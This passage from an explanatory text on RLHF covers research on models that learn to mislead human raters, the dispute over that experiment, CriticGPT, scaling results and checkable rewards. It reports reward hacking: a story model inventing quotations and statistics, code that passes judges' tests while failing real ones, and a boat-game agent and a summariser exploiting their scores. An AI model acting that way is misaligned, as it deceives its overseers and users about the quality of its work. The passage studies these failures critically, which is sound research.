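| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up doing worse than chance, even though they worked at least as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model's training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterward.

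The trained story model argued more consistently and supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the judges relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test a judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the problem's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its error was easier to see.

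#### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the story task. During training, the program cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were not given the story. Because the model could not find the right answer and the reward could not be used to identify it, training could only make the model's arguments more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with this setup, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98 per cent of the time.

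They then switched to a newer model that could process the whole story, gave the story to the reward model as well, and had the policy reason step by step. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 in the original experiment. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with human judges. In the programming task they found milder cuts, affecting about a third of the problems. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code.

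Wen and colleagues replied, in a section of *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers cut long texts to save computation, and that they had left the story out of the reward model's input on purpose because people with little time cannot check a long document either. This fairly describes much rating work, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention either restriction.

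The human results are still evidence that training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct, and that careful judges may not notice. But they are poor evidence that RLHF usually has this effect. The rerun suggests that when the model can find the correct answer and the reward can distinguish it from wrong ones, being right is an easier way to get a high score than just sounding right. The danger is greatest when neither condition holds, such as when a question is at the limit of the model's knowledge and the rater cannot check the answer.

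#### Criticism written by a model

One remedy is to help raters find mistakes. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reads an answer, usually a piece of code, and lists its faults. To train it, OpenAI had people insert mistakes into code that ChatGPT had written and describe them, so OpenAI knew which faults a good criticism should mention. A rater who reads the criticism can check a specific claim, such as that a function fails on an empty list, which is much easier than searching for an unknown error.

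CriticGPT sometimes reports faults that do not exist, and a hurried rater may believe it. It also learned from human ratings, so it can pick up the weaknesses it is supposed to correct. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such tools have not tested them on subtle errors that mislead people. A tool that catches ordinary bugs, or bugs that people planted, may not catch errors that survived training because raters missed them.

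Their own experiment is a reason for caution. They tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on programs from their RLHF model.

### How far RLHF scales

More training against such imperfect rewards, learned from ratings, should bring limited gains. Hou and colleagues reported limited gains in *Does RLHF Scale?* With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF improved average performance on reasoning tests by 4.4 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter policy, but by only 1.9 per cent for a policy with about 200 billion parameters.

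The large model's smaller gain may partly reflect a higher starting score. With invented starting scores of 48 per cent for the small model and 80 for the large one, a 4.4-point gain corrects about 8 per cent of the small model's errors, while a 1.9-point gain corrects almost 10 per cent of the large model's. A smaller gain in points can therefore be an equal or larger proportional reduction in errors. Gao and colleagues also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy benefited less than one with 1.2 billion. But the two reached their highest true score at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one.

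The trend during training is more worrying. As Hou and colleagues trained on more prompts, the reward rose steadily, but scores in mathematics and programming improved quickly at first and then hardly moved. After those early gains, the policy mainly got better at earning reward.

Larger reward models helped on some tasks. With four answers per prompt, replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the average score over five tests from 52.3 to 53.5. But on a test of general conversation, the smaller reward model gave better results. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one fitted the noise in people's preferences, which depend partly on chance or taste, unlike the answers to mathematics problems.

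Newer results mostly support this distinction. Aouad and colleagues' rule implies that no affordable number of ratings will keep the gains growing at their early pace. *ProRL* suggests that reinforcement learning itself is less limited when the answers can be checked. So "larger policies gain less" is a reasonable summary of training against a fixed reward learned from preferences, but a poor forecast for training with a more reliable reward.

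### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers don't need a rater's opinion because a program can check the answer. Confident wording then doesn't raise the score of a wrong answer.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1, announced in September 2024, drew attention to how much reinforcement learning could improve performance on such tasks. Hou and colleagues note that OpenAI did not disclose the specific methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published much more about its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and working code and did not use a reward model trained on preferences.

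A reward for the final answer gives no information about which steps were good. Hou and colleagues tried to get this information without human labour. A model writes several continuations from each step of a solution, and a program counts how many end in the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed from one step but only one of eight from the next, the later step probably contains a mistake. A reward model trained on labels produced this way was better at picking correct solutions to mathematics problems than one trained only on final answers. Its advantage was inconsistent in science and programming, for which it had no step-by-step labels.

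People's ratings still matter for everything a program cannot check, such as whether a frog story is funny, a letter of condolence strikes the right tone or an explanation suits a child. DeepSeek went back to reward models for such general requests in the last stage of R1's training. OpenAI's list of rewards in 2025 included both correctness and whether users like the answer. People also choose which problems to include and how much each reward counts. AI companies are trying to extend checking to fields such as finance by having experts write detailed criteria, but a language model usually has to apply them, so the grader can again be wrong.

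Models can also exploit automatic graders. Wen and colleagues cite a model steering a boat in a video game that learned to circle and hit the same target repeatedly because this earned points. They also mention a summarising model that learned to score well on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by writing text that people could barely read. In their own programming experiment, the reward was automatic and depended only on whether the program passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to pass simple tests, including ones that the judges made up later, without solving more of the problems.

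When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But that reward required full sets of tests for the programs and, for the stories, answers that several people had agreed on without a time limit. Most requests to a chatbot don't come with tests or agreed answers.
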